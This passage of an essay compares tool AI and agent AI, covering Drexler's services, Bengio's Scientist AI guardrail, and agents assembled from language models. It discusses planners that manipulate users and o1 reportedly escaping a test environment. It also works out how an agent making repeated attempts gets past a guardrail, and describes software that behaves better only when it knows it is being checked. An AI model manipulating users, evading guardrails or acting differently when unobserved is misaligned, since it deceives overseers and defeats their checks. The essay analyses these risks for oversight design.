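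Another argument for tools is that people can test their advice before acting on it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if a team released an all-powerful agent based on a theory, even one that 100 of the best-qualified people had checked, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and its users can drop individual review steps once they have seen them work.

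Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) accepted that a planner of this kind might be the best design, but argued that it would need much the same safety work as an agent. One difficulty is displaying the tool's output in a form that users can check. If a player asks Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Users of a tool that proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

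Developers could require the tool to give explanations that people understand and believe, but the tool would then choose its words for their effect. Yudkowsky adapts a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and close, and the patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This objection works against tools that choose what to report based on the effects the report will have. Karnofsky had in mind a fixed way of displaying results, which is enough for a list of streets. It is less clear that a fixed display could make a plan for a new protein understandable, and people would most want a very intelligent tool for plans like that.

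### What the advice is selected for

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a more precise version of the distinction. A system can select the advice that would have the best results if the client followed it, or the advice that will have the best results once the client has seen it. Only the second method favours manipulating the client.

Suppose a route planner can show the shopkeeper's driver one of two rounds. Round A takes 50 minutes but uses a steep road he dislikes, so half the time he drives his own 80-minute round instead. Showing him A leads to an average of 65 minutes. Round B takes 60 minutes, and he always follows it. A planner that scores each round by how long it takes if followed will show A, while one that scores it by how long the driver actually takes after seeing it will show B. If the second planner can also choose the wording, it will do better still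 by showing A without mentioning the steep road, which brings the average down to 50 minutes.

The adaptation test can distinguish these planners if the tester varies how the driver responds to advice. The first planner will keep showing A, while the second will change its output. This is more useful than asking whether a planner is an agent in general, because it identifies which effect the planner is steering towards.

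Such steering can be easy to miss. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views, which make their clicks more predictable. The recommender would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. But if developers build that model from past clicks, the predictions will change when people start reacting differently to recommendations, and so will the recommendations. The system then adapts to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

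Even when an honest planner is available, customers may prefer one that flatters them. A company that keeps whichever version sells best is then selecting advice for its effect on customers. Drexler accepts that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages".

Honest advice could also lead a user to turn the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that the best plan uses the user's resources well, and the AI is one of them. If the shopkeeper asks how to get customers to pay their bills, the correct answer may be to let the software pursue the payments.

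### Why people build agents anyway

Yudkowsky noted that most software already acts without human approval, as when a car changes its fuel mix. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push AI the same way. If a human check takes half the time of each financial trade, improving the software can at most double the speed. The checks may also become less useful as the software improves. From around 2007, chess matches between teams of humans and computers were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, including misclicks.

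Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can match any tool by only communicating, and it can also seek out the data it needs. Suppose software has to find the order size, between 1 and 1,000, at which a supplier starts giving a discount. If it can choose which sizes to ask about, it can halve the range each time and needs about ten questions, whereas learning from random past orders may take around a thousand orders to be as precise. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned go by predicting human moves, and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

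The second argument is a weaker reason to expect that people will use agents. Many of Gwern's examples concern choices made inside a computation or during training, such as which part of an image to process. A network can make those choices and still only display an answer, and a player could use the trained AlphaGo as an adviser. The claim that agents can match any tool is also only about performance, and leaves out the harm their mistakes could do.

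The economic argument has held up well. According to a comment on *AGI isn't just a technology*, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's language model in June 2020, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. By late 2026, AI agents are widely used and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But people do not want autonomy for every task. The students who tried OpenClaw strongly preferred that it ask before emailing a professor.

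The record on intelligence is more mixed. Language models gained a lot of general ability from predicting existing text, which is about as passive as learning can be. Developers then made them better at long tasks by training them on the results of their own attempts, as Gwern would have expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such training makes systems more driven whether or not developers want this. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. This example is a good reason not to assume that a capable system will stay within its instructions, but o1 could already run commands, so it is weaker evidence about software that can only print an answer.

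### Bounded services

Drexler thinks that highly capable AI need not be one agent with broad goals. It could consist of many services, each of which performs a task "in bounded time with bounded resources" (*Reframing Superintelligence*, EA Global talk, 2018). For example, a translation program takes in a text and returns a translation. Knowing more about the world would make it translate better without giving it any aim beyond translating the text it is given.

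This picture separates making a system from using it. A training algorithm improves a product without performing the product's task, and the product does not change itself once it is in use. Drexler argues that once developers can automate the making of new services, they have little practical reason to build a single self-modifying agent. Separate services can also check each other's work, and a fixed program cannot adapt its behaviour to collude with another.

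Drexler's picture of AI as services includes agents with limited tasks, so the spread of AI agents does not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be people handing open-ended goals to a single system that kept running and improving itself. In 2026, one general model may translate, write code and plan a trip, which is less specialised than the services picture suggests, but users still mostly give it a task and expect it to finish. Drexler's review after four years, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, concluded that the services picture fitted "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything Drexler had anticipated.

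Limits on each service do not guarantee limits on the system they form. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that interactions between services may produce unintended agent-like behaviour.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more specific design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to reflect its uncertainty. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. As of late 2026, the leading public models still work as agents.

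The Scientist AI proposal includes using the system as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. This answers part of Gwern's economic argument, because people could keep their agents and add a non-agent to check them without waiting for a human.

A guardrail is harder to rely on when the agent can keep trying. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If the agent tries 20,000 harmful variants of a plan, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive the guardrail and simply selects whatever passes. Limiting the number of attempts, or stopping the agent after a few refusals, would help more than a small improvement in accuracy.

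### Agents assembled from tools

A language model's basic operation is to take a text and predict how it continues. The shopkeeper could connect one to her email and sales records with a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Send the model a text containing a goal ("get the overdue bills paid"), a list of available commands and a record of everything done so far.
2. Read off the command that the model predicts should come next.
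3. Run that command.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 1.

On the first round, the model might predict a command to list the overdue accounts, and on the second, one to email the café. If the email bounces, the program adds that to the record, and a likely next command is to look up the café's phone number. The model only predicts text, the email program only sends what it receives, and the short program only passes text between them. But the system they form changes course when something fails, so it passes the adaptation test. An observer could also predict its behavior better from its goal than from any short list of rules.

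Kenton and colleagues analyse a simpler arrangement from machine learning, in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic is scored only on its accuracy, and the actor only on following the critic. Neither has the reward as its goal, but together they steer towards it. Someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward. The analysis counts both parts as agents with narrow goals, so it shows only that a system can have a goal that none of its parts has.

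Karnofsky's tools and agents differ at step 3 of the shopkeeper's loop. If the program displays the command instead of running it, she has an adviser again. The change from displaying commands to running them is so small that anyone with access to an advisory model can make it, and the model's developer cannot rule it out by examining the model alone. Even if the code stays the same, when the shopkeeper approves every suggestion without reading it, she is performing step 3 herself, and the result is much the same as if the program ran the commands.

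She can still restrict the assembled system. She might let it read accounts and draft emails but not send them, stop it after ten rounds, or erase the record between jobs. These limits are set in ordinary code, which she can test or prove correct, though she cannot do the same for the model. She can also have an agent write a tool and then use the tool without the agent, as users of the proof checker con-leche do.

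### If the difference is one of degree

Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of weak delegation needs only a small repair if there is no sharp line between tools and agents, because only the condition about the delegate's intention depends on that line. For a system in between, the shopkeeper could ask what it would do if the task became difficult. The billing program would stop or give a wrong total, whereas the assembled system might look for another way to get the bills paid, even one she would not have allowed.

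The legal view hardly changes, because it depends on whether something is a person, not on whether it has goals. Desai and Riedl point out that computer scientists use "agent" for an instrument that augments its user's capacity, while agency in law extends the principal's legal personality. More adaptable software is still an instrument in this sense. But when the programmer specifies a goal and the software finds the method, it is harder to judge a contract by what the programmer knew, as the court did in *Quoine*.

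Among philosophers of trust, Jones has the most to settle because she restricted trust to agents. If agency comes in degrees, she would have to say how much agency trust requires. Hawley requires a commitment, and a system can adapt very well without making one. Nguyen's account needs no change, because people can stop questioning a rope just as they can stop questioning an AI agent.

People who treat building tools and building successors as one problem can already place both on a single scale, but the requirements for a system change with its position on that scale. A planner that scores a driver's rounds only by their length needs a correct map, but one that also considers how the driver will react needs some limit on what it may do to him as well.

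The main question for principal-agent theory is whether the software responds to checks, as the clerk does. The shopkeeper can test this by varying how often she checks, telling the software how often that is, and comparing its work. If its work stays the same, checking only finds errors. If its work improves when it is told she is checking, she has to treat it more like the clerk and keep it from predicting which bills she will look at.

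Such a system would also make testing before use less reliable, because handling 3,000 bills correctly in a test is weak evidence of how it will handle bills when it sees signs that nobody is checking. Checking each result is more reliable than testing beforehand if the check, like Freivalds's test, can also detect errors that an agent has deliberately made hard to notice.
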